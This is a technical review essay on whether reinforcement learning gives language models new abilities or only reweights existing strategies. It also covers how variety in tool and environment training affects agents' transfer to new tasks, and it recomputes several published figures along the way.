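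The proof assumes that all tasks draw on one finite set of strategies, and that the base model uses each strategy with some positive probability. It also assumes that training adjusts linear weights on fixed features, and that the model can fit all the training answers. The features of different training problems must be orthogonal, with zero overlap, though Cheng and colleagues say that linear independence is enough. To show that choosing better strategies improves the score on a new task, they also assume that training does not change how well the model carries out each strategy on that task.

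Real training changes the internal features and can also improve execution. The assumption of a fixed strategy library matters most for the wider debate because it rules out new strategies from the start. The theory therefore shows that reweighting could produce the observed gains and losses, but not whether RL also does something else. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps or the surviving sets in Qwen or Gemma, so the theory can be made to fit a gain or a loss on almost any benchmark after the fact.

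Under the same framework, SFT might cause more forgetting than RL because it reinforces only the demonstrated strategies, while RL reinforces every strategy that earns the reward.

### An experiment with known strategies

*Select and Improve* reports an experiment in which the researchers knew which strategies the model had learned. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers. In half the problems, the model gets a starting number and must find the result of several operations. In the other half, it gets the result and must find the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second.

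Three versions of the model each learned from one type of example solution: forwards, backwards, or in a direction picked at random. Each version was then trained with RL on an equal mix of both kinds of problem. These problems had six to nine steps, compared with two to five in the examples. The scores are for new problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies in the examples | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
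|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

The model that had both strategies learned within about 40 updates to use the right one for each problem, rather than one for all of them. This fits the theory of Cheng and colleagues, in which the strategies that survive training depend on the task.

The forward-only model never learned to work backwards. It stayed at 11% on problems whose answer is the starting number, even though RL trained it on plenty of them. The backward-only model had the opposite weakness, but it rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suited it, so RL also improved how well a model carried out a strategy it already had. Training on short problems did not produce this improvement.

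This is good evidence that the strategies a model has before RL can limit what RL achieves. But it comes from one small model and one artificial task, and a larger model would have many more strategies after ordinary pretraining.

### Does RL ever add a new ability?

Cheng and colleagues found the most striking counterexample to Yue and colleagues in BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles about moving boxes to their targets. After mathematical training, Qwen's Pass@1 on these puzzles rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30% even though its Pass@1 fell. On one puzzle, Gemma succeeded in none of its 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards.

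Reweighting can account for this if the base model almost never used the strategy that training favoured. The base model failed all 1,024 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.29%, so the rate on this puzzle rose at least 250-fold. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, and no finite number of failures can prove that the base model could never produce a solution. In practice, the puzzle was practically impossible to solve in a few attempts before training and fairly easy afterwards.

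Losses can be just as sharp. One CodeContests problem requires a program to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen's base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After the model was trained on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of its attempts failed by running out of time. Its Pass@1 on the whole benchmark still rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

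Cheng and colleagues prove that Pass@N depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1/N. Small benchmarks therefore give unstable results at large N. Qwen's Pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83% on AIME 2024 and rose from 77% to 83% on AIME 2025, but each change came from two questions out of 30. For three of those four questions, the version of the model that solved the question did so in between one and three of its 1,024 attempts.

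Other studies have also found that models start solving some problems during RL and stop solving others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model came to solve some of them during RL, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training continued. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

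Several replies propose explanations for when coverage widens. Cheng and colleagues cite a report that prolonged training widens it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training may narrow coverage because it exploits what already works, while longer training can widen it because it explores more.

In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL raised Pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining often doesn't leave that room on standard mathematics and code tasks, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion beyond the base model's abilities there.

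*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) responds differently, by proposing a version of Pass@N that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. This matters most in mathematics, where a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach some short answers by luck.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher Pass@1 and Pass@256 across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because its method includes guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, the result shows that training that includes RL can widen coverage, but not that practice alone would have done so. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model widens coverage.

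### New combinations of old skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL can teach a model to combine known skills in ways it had not seen, and that the habit of combining them then transfers to new settings. *Primitives and Paths* concludes that reweighting alone cannot explain all the gains from RL.

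Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had in training, as well as expressions with unfamiliar structures. It learned balanced expressions, which split the calculation evenly between two parts, before deeply nested ones.

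Some of the evidence is unfavourable. In a further test in *Select and Improve*, the model had learned both kinds of arithmetic problem but had seen no examples that chained them together. Its performance did not improve after RL on chains of three to five problems. When the earlier examples included chains of two, the model learned to solve the longer ones.

*OMEGA* (2025) found that RL greatly improved performance on familiar mathematical tasks but left accuracy near zero in most settings that needed a new kind of solution. In one setting, the base model had done unusually well on the unfamiliar problems, but RL undid that success.

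These results conflict less if combining skills is itself a skill that models can have to different degrees. A model with some experience of combining skills can extend that ability to new cases, while a model with none may never produce a success for RL to reinforce. RL would still depend on what the model learned earlier, but a new combination could be useful enough that it matters little in practice whether it counts as a new strategy.

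### Testing the view with tools

Cheng and colleagues used no tools when they counted strategies and measured Pass@N, but one of their transfer benchmarks, ToolUse, requires the model to write a tool call. Qwen's score on ToolUse fell by 8.2 points and Gemma's rose by 9.3. All the published ToolUse scores are consistent with a test of 97 prompts. If the test is that size, each change is only about 1.3 standard errors.

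In one ToolUse example, the prompt is a request for five facts about axolotls. Qwen's base model writes a single correct call and stops. The trained model writes the same call, then requests the output, generates the rest of the exchange itself and repeats the call, so the grader marks it wrong. Continuing until there is an answer is a sensible habit in mathematics, but many harnesses would have paused the model after its first call and run the tool, so the lower score may be a poor measure of how well it would work as an agent.

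*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool on 200 questions and varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt. Some questions require two searches in order, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. On 100 of these, Pass@1 fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, but Pass@64 rose from 77% to 81%, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics.

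Zhai and colleagues describe this as a wider capability boundary and attribute it to reweighting. The trained model favoured existing search strategies that more often led to a correct answer, and it used slightly more distinct sequences of searches than the base model. However, the gain comes from five newly solved questions and one lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

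Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger differences. On four interactive tasks, including BFCL, RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had fewer turns.

The trained agents chose better actions after a mistake, but not in general. In a multi-turn coding task, the trained Qwen3-4B chose the better next step in only 46.8% of the situations that both it and the base model faced. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it did so in 67.3%. Continuing from the same mistakes, the trained model solved 38.5% of the tasks and the base model solved 22.9%.

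On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost as much probability as its own, but complete successful trajectories were on average about e²²⁸ times more probable under the trained model. Small changes at each turn can therefore make a long run achievable in practice. The ratio applies to the exact text of those runs, and the base model might succeed with different wording.

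Neither team set out to test unfamiliar tools. A direct test of the theory could use the simulated airline and proceed as follows.

1. Pick requests that several strategies can solve, such as looking up the booking from the user ID or asking the customer for its number, and others that only one strategy can solve.
2. Run the base model many times on each request and record how often it uses each strategy.
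3. Choose mathematical training problems that reward a known strategy, such as deriving missing information from what is given. Estimate their overlap with the airline requests from the base model's internal features, and write down which requests should become easier or harder.
4. Train the model, then measure its strategies, Pass@1 and Pass@N under the same turn limit.
5. Repeat with training problems that reward a different strategy, which should move the gains and losses to different requests.

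The researchers would also have to record the strategy at every turn. In the theory, the model chooses a strategy once, but an agent that gets an error from its first lookup can switch to asking the customer.

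## The view that the make-up of the training environments decides

If training strengthens the strategies that its tasks reward, the contents of those tasks should largely determine which strategies transfer. A model trained only with a search engine can succeed with one routine of searching and reading, while a model given a different set of tools in every task has to read the schemas and plan afresh, a habit that should also help with tools it has never seen. On this view, researchers who find little transfer have mostly trained their models in too few environments or in ones that were too similar.

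In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in general terms that an agent needs practice in many different environments to learn to adapt. They define an environment by its rules: which actions it offers, what those actions change, what the agent sees and what feedback it gets. Further attempts at the same tasks, or new tasks under the same rules, make an agent better only under those rules. Two environments count as the same if an agent could not tell them apart by interacting with them, so rewriting a shop's hidden code adds no variety. The paper contains no training experiment, and they accept that a company whose tools rarely change may gain more from extra tasks than from extra environments.

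### Varying the tools

In *DIVE*, Chen and colleagues varied both the pool of tools and the selection that came with each task. The 373 tools range from web search to databases of drugs, proteins and share prices, and each training task came with 15 to 50 of them. To make sure every task had a solution, they ran the tools before writing the question. A language model starts from a topic such as a drug, calls tools to collect facts about it, then writes a question that those facts answer. It goes through these steps three times, and the questions get harder. One medical task comes with 40 tools and involves, among other things, finding the difference between the two tablet strengths of a particular diabetes drug.

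They then trained Qwen3-8B by SFT on different mixtures, for 300 updates each. The table gives the mean of ten published scores on nine outside benchmarks, in percent. The base model's mean is 14.2%.

| Tools in the training tasks | 12,000 examples | 48,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing only (2 tools) | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Finance and general tools (174) | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| Four specialist domains and general tools (373) | 29.9 | 31.8 |

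Quadrupling the search data to 48,000 examples added about one point, while 12,000 examples with the full pool scored seven points higher than the larger search set. The extra search data raised the score on GAIA, where most questions call for searching, from 38.1% to 47.8%. On one part of FinSearchComp, a test of financial research, it lowered the score from 55.1% to 51.3%, which widened the deficit against the varied mixture from 6.9 to 10.7 points.

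Training only on search made the model worse at tasks that required specialized tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the base model scored 10.8%, while the search-trained models scored 4.4% with 12,000 examples and 4.2% with 48,000. On MedAgentBench, the base model scored 38.4%, while the search-trained models scored 22.9% with 12,000 examples and 29.7% with 48,000. The model trained on the varied mixture of 12,000 examples scored 12.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 47.6% on MedAgentBench.

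Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the patterns of tool use in the examples. They sorted these patterns into 222 classes by whether the agent retrieves information, processes it or does both, and by how the tool calls depend on one another. The search-only examples covered 65 classes, all involving only retrieval. The varied examples covered 153, including many in which the agent retrieves data and then computes something from it.

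The comparison of data amounts has a weakness, however, because the models given 48,000 examples may have trained on less than half of them. The paper gives a batch size of 64, so 300 updates use 19,200 trajectories if each item in a batch is one trajectory. The comparison of tool pools used 12,000 examples, which avoids this problem, and adding three domains to finance produced a gain of eight points.

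Chen and colleagues also argue that RL amplifies the benefit of variety. RL after SFT added an average of 4.6 points with one domain, 3.5 with two, 4.5 with three and 5.6 with four. This is weak support, since the trend is uneven and the number of RL tasks grew with the number of domains, from 800 to 3,200.

### A scaling law for synthetic apps

With their 849 trained models, Szot and colleagues could fit a formula. The models came in four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2B to 27B, and learned from different subsets of 458,752 tasks. Four settings describe each subset:

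- A is the number of apps, from 8 to 64. An app has a median of 144 functions.
- T is the number of task instructions per app.
- S is the number of different starting databases for each instruction.
- D is the number of batches of data in each database. With D = 1 the database holds only what the task requires, and each further batch adds distracting records.

For the instruction "buy a red mug", the minimum database contains the mug and the customer's account. Raising S gives the agent the same request in several shops, while raising D adds similar products and old orders to each shop. The total number of tasks is N = A × T × S, so adding distractors does not increase the number of tasks.

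The formula predicts a score P, averaged over AppWorld and the held-out apps, on a scale where 0 is the model before training and 1 is the best result of any trained model:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × [σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)]^ν

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x grows, and the other constants are fitted separately for each model size. The part with A, S and D sets a ceiling, and the part with T gives the share of that ceiling the model reaches.

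For the 9B model, c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. For a varied mixture of 32,768 tasks with A = 64, T = 128, S = 4 and D = 4, log₂(A·S·D) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 and log₂ T = 7.

Ceiling = σ(−0.25 + 0.236 × 10) = σ(2.11) = 0.892

Share = [σ(−0.41 + 0.495 × 7)]^1.46 = 0.955^1.46 = 0.935

P = 0.892 × 0.935 = 0.834

A task-heavy mixture of the same size (A = 32, T = 1,024, S = 1, D = 2) has a share of 0.985 but a ceiling of only 0.762, so P = 0.751.

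The formula also explains why variety comes to matter more than the number of tasks as budgets grow. The next table shows the relative increase in P for the 9B model when one setting doubles. Both rows use S = 1 and D = 2.

| Starting mixture | Total tasks | Doubling instructions per app | Doubling apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apps, 8 instructions each | 64 | +17% | +8% |
| 32 apps, 1,024 instructions each | 32,768 | +0.6% | +5% |

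With eight instructions per app, the model is still far below its ceiling, and more practice in the same apps helps most. With 1,024, it has almost reached the ceiling and can improve much further only if the ceiling rises. The 9B model's measured scores follow this pattern. Training on eight apps gave the best scores with 64 to 512 tasks, and training on 64 apps was clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. One database per instruction was best up to about 512 tasks, two up to 4,096 and four beyond that. Even with 1,024 instructions, the tasks in a typical app used only 51% of its functions, so there were still functions left to practise.

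To test the formula, Szot and colleagues fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most computation, then predicted those runs. The average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. They also found a similar switch from few apps to many in SimSAT, a dataset from a different generator.

The formula treats A, S and D as interchangeable. It predicts the same benefit from doubling the apps as from doubling the distracting data, so its accuracy isn't evidence that variety of tools matters more than variety of data. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a new starting database doesn't make a new environment. The evidence for variety of tools in particular comes from the separate comparisons of 8 to 64 apps.

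The varied mixture's advantage is also modest compared with the gain that both mixtures produced. These are the 9B model's success rates in percent.

| Test | Before training | Task-heavy mixture | Varied mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out apps | 1.5 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| AppWorld | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 39.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 |

The varied mixture did better in all four comparisons, and did so with the 4B and 27B models too. But the task-heavy mixture already produced 65% to 89% of the gain. That mixture included 32 apps, so the comparison is weak evidence about training on only a handful of tools.

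Nemotron-Agentic, a different kind of dataset, did much worse. It has about 335,000 trajectories in which a language model invents the tools' responses, and training on it lowered the 9B model's AppWorld score to 20.8%. Part of the difference between the datasets may come from the interface. In the synthetic apps, the agent calls tools by writing Python in a format modelled on AppWorld's, and Szot and colleagues used the same prompt and format in every test. Their law therefore describes performance on new tools in a familiar harness, after SFT alone.

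### Other kinds of variety

Some researchers look only at the number of environments. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from none to 1,978, and the average over four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the steepest rises between 10 and 500 environments. Half of the average gain came from one test, web search in BFCL, which rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) found a smaller gain from 75 to 85 environments than from 50 to 75 and suggests that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the previous step, so a smaller gain was likely anyway.

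*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that work of this kind often uses the same harness throughout. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed the harness. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on trajectories from a simple reasoning-and-acting loop, then added trajectories from two other harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes. The average over three outside benchmarks rose from 35.8% to 45.5%, and the score on a verified version of Toolathlon from 32.4% to 46.0%. But they do not report holding the number of trajectories fixed, so some of the gain may come from more data.

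They also varied how the agent received its task. Training with a simulated user who makes one request at a time gave a score of 19.4% on Toolathlon, compared with 27.8% for training with a complete brief. Combining the two gave 32.4%. Material that is worse by itself can thus improve a mixture, as one would expect if variety itself helps.

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) offers a possible counterexample, reporting broad generalization after RL in a general computer sandbox. After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 used files, computation and outside resources more often, while its average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7.0. This suggests that a model may not need hundreds of separate schemas. But a computer can run many different programs, so one sandbox may already contain considerable variety.

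### Which single environment does the least harm?

Liu and colleagues studied which training environments do the least damage to a model's other abilities when a developer can use only one or two. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box must be pushed to a target on a grid, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble ALFWorld's but are harder.

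The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so further training could hardly lower its success rates there. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. The "RL start" had 20 updates of RL in WebShop, and the "SFT start" was trained on example trajectories from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent, with the training environment in bold.

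| Starting model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL start, no further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
| RL start, ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| RL start, WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| RL start, Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| SFT start, no further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SFT start, ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
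| SFT start, WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| SFT start, Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SFT start, SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

When training started from the SFT model, every held-out score fell. The drop in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2% after ALFWorld training is ordinary forgetting, because the model had learned most of its WebShop skill in those 20 earlier updates. A realistic training environment did not prevent such losses. ALFWorld simulates a household and resembles SciWorld, but the SciWorld score was 10% after ALFWorld training, compared with 13% after training on abstract box puzzles.

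Liu and colleagues propose two causes: how much information the agent must read in each state, and how hard the task is to plan. They measure information by the number of characters in a state and planning difficulty by the average length of an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The losses here are averages over the three other environments, from the SFT start.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Mean loss elsewhere (points) |
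|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Four environments are too few to establish a correlation. Their ranking by information agrees only loosely with their ranking by how little harm they do (a rank correlation of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation for planning difficulty is slightly higher, at 0.6. Even a perfect match between two rankings of four items would occur by chance one time in 24. The planning measure also depends heavily on how often the model fails, and it separates ALFWorld from Sokoban by only two steps. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

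The amount learned could also explain the losses, since ALFWorld training changed the model most. The researchers tested this by training longer in Sokoban, until the held-in gain reached 68.4 points, compared with 60.6 for ALFWorld. The mean loss elsewhere was 4.7 points, still smaller than after ALFWorld training, but the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, no better than after ALFWorld training. Longer training in SciWorld doubled the held-in gain there and raised the mean loss elsewhere from 2.2 to 4.0 points, so the losses depend on the length of training as well as the environment.

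### Adding irrelevant detail

An experiment on one of the two causes gives better evidence than the rankings. Liu and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into the agent's observations in about half of the training trajectories. They added greasy jars and cracked bowls to ALFWorld, advertisements to WebShop, and unreachable rubble to Sokoban. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

They measured the effect as the change in the sum of held-out scores, divided by the sum without the extra text. After ALFWorld training from the RL start, WebShop went from 15.2% to 23.8% and Sokoban from 14.0% to 11.2%, so the change is

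(23.8 + 11.2 − 15.2 − 14.0) / (15.2 + 14.0) = 5.8 / 29.2 = 19.9%

The published figure is 32.6%. All three published percentages for the RL start are higher than the success rates imply, while those for the SFT start are correct.

| Starting model and training | Mean held-out score, plain text (%) | Mean held-out score, added text (%) | Relative change, recomputed | Relative change, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
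| RL start, ALFWorld | 14.6 | 17.5 | +19.9% | +32.6% |
| RL start, WebShop | 11.8 | 14.4 | +22.0% | +35.5% |
| RL start, Sokoban | 17.8 | 23.0 | +29.6% | +42.5% |
| SFT start, ALFWorld | 16.8 | 17.9 | +7.0% | +7.0% |
| SFT start, WebShop | 13.3 | 17.7 | +33.4% | +33.4% |
| SFT start, Sokoban | 22.3 | 23.6 | +5.7% | +5.7% |

The effect is smaller than published but positive in all six cases, and the held-in gains hardly changed. The extra text mostly reduced forgetting. For instance, the 23.8% on WebShop is still well below the original 34.4%.

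The agent may simply have learned to ignore clutter, which is a narrower explanation than saying that rich information helps in general. This fits the finding by Szot and colleagues that databases with more distracting records gave better results at large budgets. Liu and colleagues did not run a similar experiment on planning difficulty, because changing it would mean changing the tasks themselves.

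### Warm-up and reasoning

The two starting models also show that SFT before RL can either reduce or increase the loss from training on another domain. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell by 56% with the RL start but by only 11% with the SFT start, whose examples had included WebShop but not Sokoban. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score was almost unchanged with the RL start (12.5% to 12.8%) but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the SFT start.

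The warm-up thus protected performance in the environments it contained but hurt performance in one it left out. It also complicates the ranking of environments, because SciWorld supplied most of the SFT examples. A model that then trained in SciWorld was already familiar with the material, which may partly explain why it forgot so little.

In a further set of runs, the models had to act without writing any reasoning first. From the RL start, ALFWorld training then worked slightly better in ALFWorld itself, at 77.0% instead of 73.0%, but WebShop collapsed to 0.8% instead of 15.2%. From the SFT start, WebShop ended at 1.0% instead of 30.5%. Most other held-out scores were lower too, although Sokoban's was higher in three of five comparisons. (Liu and colleagues give some of these declines as more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate.)

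They conclude that reasoning keeps a model from relying on shortcuts that work in only one environment. But the models also had to act without reasoning during the tests, and there are no scores for the starting models tested that way. Some of the collapse may therefore come from testing the models without reasoning rather than from what they learned in training.

### Coverage or transfer?

A high score on a new tool is not enough to show transfer. Suppose an agent trained on ten thousand functions does well with a hotel booking system it has never seen. It may have learned a general method for using unfamiliar functions, which would be transfer. Or its training may have included a dozen booking systems with nearly the same functions for searching, reserving and cancelling, in which case it had already learned how to use a system like the hotel's.

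The more variety a developer adds, the harder it becomes to tell these apart. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes diversity as "broad and non-redundant coverage" of tasks, states, tools and wording. A large enough training set leaves few realistic tests that are actually out-of-distribution.

*DIVE* shows how the two can mix. After SFT and RL, the model gained an average of 28 points on the six scores from benchmarks that use search, browsing or code execution, tools that were all in the training pool. It gained 16 on the four benchmarks with specialized tools. One of these four is about finance, the subject of nearly half the training tools, and the gain there was 32 points. The gain on SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon was about 7.5. Coverage would produce this pattern, though differences in difficulty could account for part of it. The training questions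 also followed the form of questions from GAIA, BrowseComp and HLE, three of the supposedly new benchmarks.

When Chen and colleagues replaced some of the finance examples with medical ones, keeping the total at 12,000, the GAIA score rose from 32.0% to 45.5%. This result is harder to explain by coverage, because GAIA is not a medical test and search was available in both mixtures. The medical examples may have given the model more practice at searching. If they didn't, variety in the training mixture seems to help beyond the added subject.

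Coverage may be enough for a company that only wants a working agent. To find out whether variety also produces transfer, researchers would have to leave whole kinds of tools out of training. Removing individual functions is too weak a test, since Zeng and colleagues found that it made little difference when the types of task stayed the same. Researchers could use the generator of Szot and colleagues, which sorts apps into eight categories, such as shopping, music and finance. Their training mixtures all include all eight categories, so even the held-out apps belong to familiar ones. A new experiment could drop finance and train two models, one on many apps from a few of the other categories and one on the same number of apps from all seven. Both models would get the same number of tasks and databases. If variety produces transfer, the second model should do better on finance apps, which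 neither has seen.

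## Whether a learned strategy survives a change of task

The four views first disagree about whether a model that has learned a good strategy keeps using it when the task changes. The model should keep the strategy if training builds working habits, but it may drop it as soon as the problems look unfamiliar if gains are local. Scores alone can't show which happens, so Pang and Wang designed a task in which the written reasoning shows the strategy.

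### Deriving and guessing

The task is to find digit strings x such that f(x) = y. Different inputs can give the same output, so a task can ask for several. One function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, treating the first digit as the one after the last. For example, a task might give y = 2222 and ask for two inputs.

A model that derives the answer starts from two constraints: neighbouring digits must differ by 2, and so must the last and first digits. Two steps therefore go up and two go down. Starting from 4 and alternating gives 4646, and starting from 5 gives 5757.

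A model that enumerates writes down a whole string, such as 1234, applies the function to get 1113, and then tries another string. Of the 10,000 four-digit strings, 40 are correct, so random guessing would take about 250 tries per correct answer. If y is a row of ten 2s, at most 2,016 of the ten billion possible strings are correct, or about one in five million. Deriving an answer works almost the same way at this length, because the model only has to continue the alternation.

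Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 50,000 such tasks built from 18 functions. The outputs had four to six digits, and the model had to give two inputs per task. The familiar test kept these settings but used six held-out functions, which share many operations with the training functions. Of the four harder tests, one required three to six inputs, another used outputs of six to ten digits, a third made both changes, and the fourth used functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input. A sample task from the fourth test has a nine-digit output and requires three inputs, so that test appears to combine new functions with the other changes.

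On the familiar test, the trained model used derivation in 85% of its responses and scored about 91%. When only the number of inputs changed, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the three harder tests, the model used derivation in fewer than half of its responses, and accuracy fell to 6.0% when input and output lengths differed. In most failed responses, the model kept trying digits until it reached the length limit.

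### What one-to-one functions restored

Pang and Wang then trained another copy on an equal mix of these tasks and tasks with one-to-one functions, such as reversing a string and adding 1 to every digit. Each added task has exactly one correct input, so the added tasks are less like the harder tests, which require several. They are also not clearly more difficult than the original tasks.

Adding one-to-one functions left accuracy on the familiar test about the same. On the functions that change the length, the share of responses that used derivation rose from 48.0% to 91.6%, and accuracy rose from 6.0% to 25.2%. Two repetitions with new random seeds and training data gave similar results. Over the three runs, accuracy averaged 5.3% without the one-to-one functions and 21.7% with them. Adding more many-to-one functions instead did not help, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having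 more functions.

More frequent derivation probably explains only part of the gain. If all the first model's successes on the length-changing functions came from derivation, its derivations succeeded 6.0 / 0.48 = 12.5% of the time. At that rate, using derivation in 91.6% of responses would give a score of 0.916 × 12.5% = 11.5%, less than half of the mixed model's 25.2%. Unless the two models used derivation on problems of very different difficulty, the mixed training must also have improved how well the model carried out derivations.

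Results from other training mixtures confirm that choosing derivation isn't enough to get the right answer. When three quarters of the training tasks were one-to-one, the model used derivation most often, but it was less accurate than the model trained on the equal mix. In one response it set up a chain of conditions correctly and solved the early ones, but then wrote that it would solve the others "similarly" and submitted two wrong strings.

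The mixed model also did better on ordinary mathematics, averaging 39.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the model trained only on many-to-one functions and 35.1% for the original model. But most of the difference between the two trained models comes from seven questions in three small competitions.

### Information gained per step

Pang and Wang explain the result by how quickly each strategy narrows the set of possible answers. If there are |Y| candidates and |Y*| of them are correct, the model needs

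D = log₂(|Y| / |Y*|)

bits of information to find a correct one. For y = 2222, that is log₂(10,000 / 40), or about 8 bits. Rejecting one wrong string leaves 9,999 candidates and gains only 0.00014 bits. Working out that the first two digits must differ by 2 leaves 1,600 candidates and gains 2.6 bits. With ten 2s, the model needs at least 22 bits, so a strategy that gains little per step runs out of room.

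The reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still favour steps that gain more information. Let p_t be the chance of eventual success given everything the model has written up to step t. A step contributes p_{t+1} − p_t, and over a whole attempt these contributions add up to the reward minus the initial chance of success. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but Pang and Wang show that with large groups its average update is proportional to one that credits each token with its own contribution. The updates for tokens that don't affect the chance of success cancel out over many attempts.

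One-to-one functions should increase the contrast between guessing and derivation, because a guessed four-digit string has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct. If this account is right, other ways of making guesses less productive should also encourage derivation. Two further experiments supported this prediction. One cut the maximum response from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, and the other banned certain digits in certain positions. Both changes increased derivation, but neither matched the equal mix in overall accuracy.

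The proof is better at explaining why training favours derivation than why the model later abandons it. It concerns success on the training tasks, where a shortcut also earns credit even if it works nowhere else. Cheng and colleagues' theory of strategy selection could explain the switch if the harder problems resembled training problems on which guessing had worked, but nobody measured that resemblance.

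To find out when each model chose its strategy, Pang and Wang used a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the model's internal activations. The classifier did better than chance on the model trained only on many-to-one functions before that model had written any reasoning, but only after the written reasoning had gone through the function on the mixed model. They suggest that the first model commits to a strategy too early. However, both models had already processed the code in the prompt before they started writing, and the mixed model enumerated so rarely that the classifier had few examples of enumeration to learn from.

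### Sorting responses into two classes

All the derivation percentages depend on labels that a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave the responses. It labeled a response as derivation if the tested model found most digits by solving conditions, and as enumeration if the tested model mostly guessed them. Its labels matched manual labels on 96 of 100 responses, so simple mistakes cannot explain a difference between 48% and 92%.

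The definitions of the labels are a bigger problem. The judge had a third label for responses that got stuck repeating themselves, and Pang and Wang merged this label with enumeration in their main results. Under the judge's instructions, a response could begin with a valid derivation and still receive this label if it spent most of its length in a loop. Pang and Wang describe the loops mainly as repeated guessing, but some of the apparent switch to enumeration may consist of derivations that got stuck. A separate count of loops on each test would show how many.

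Using only two classes also hides mixed strategies, such as solving half the string and guessing the rest. Pang and Wang acknowledge that realistic tasks allow many more combinations.

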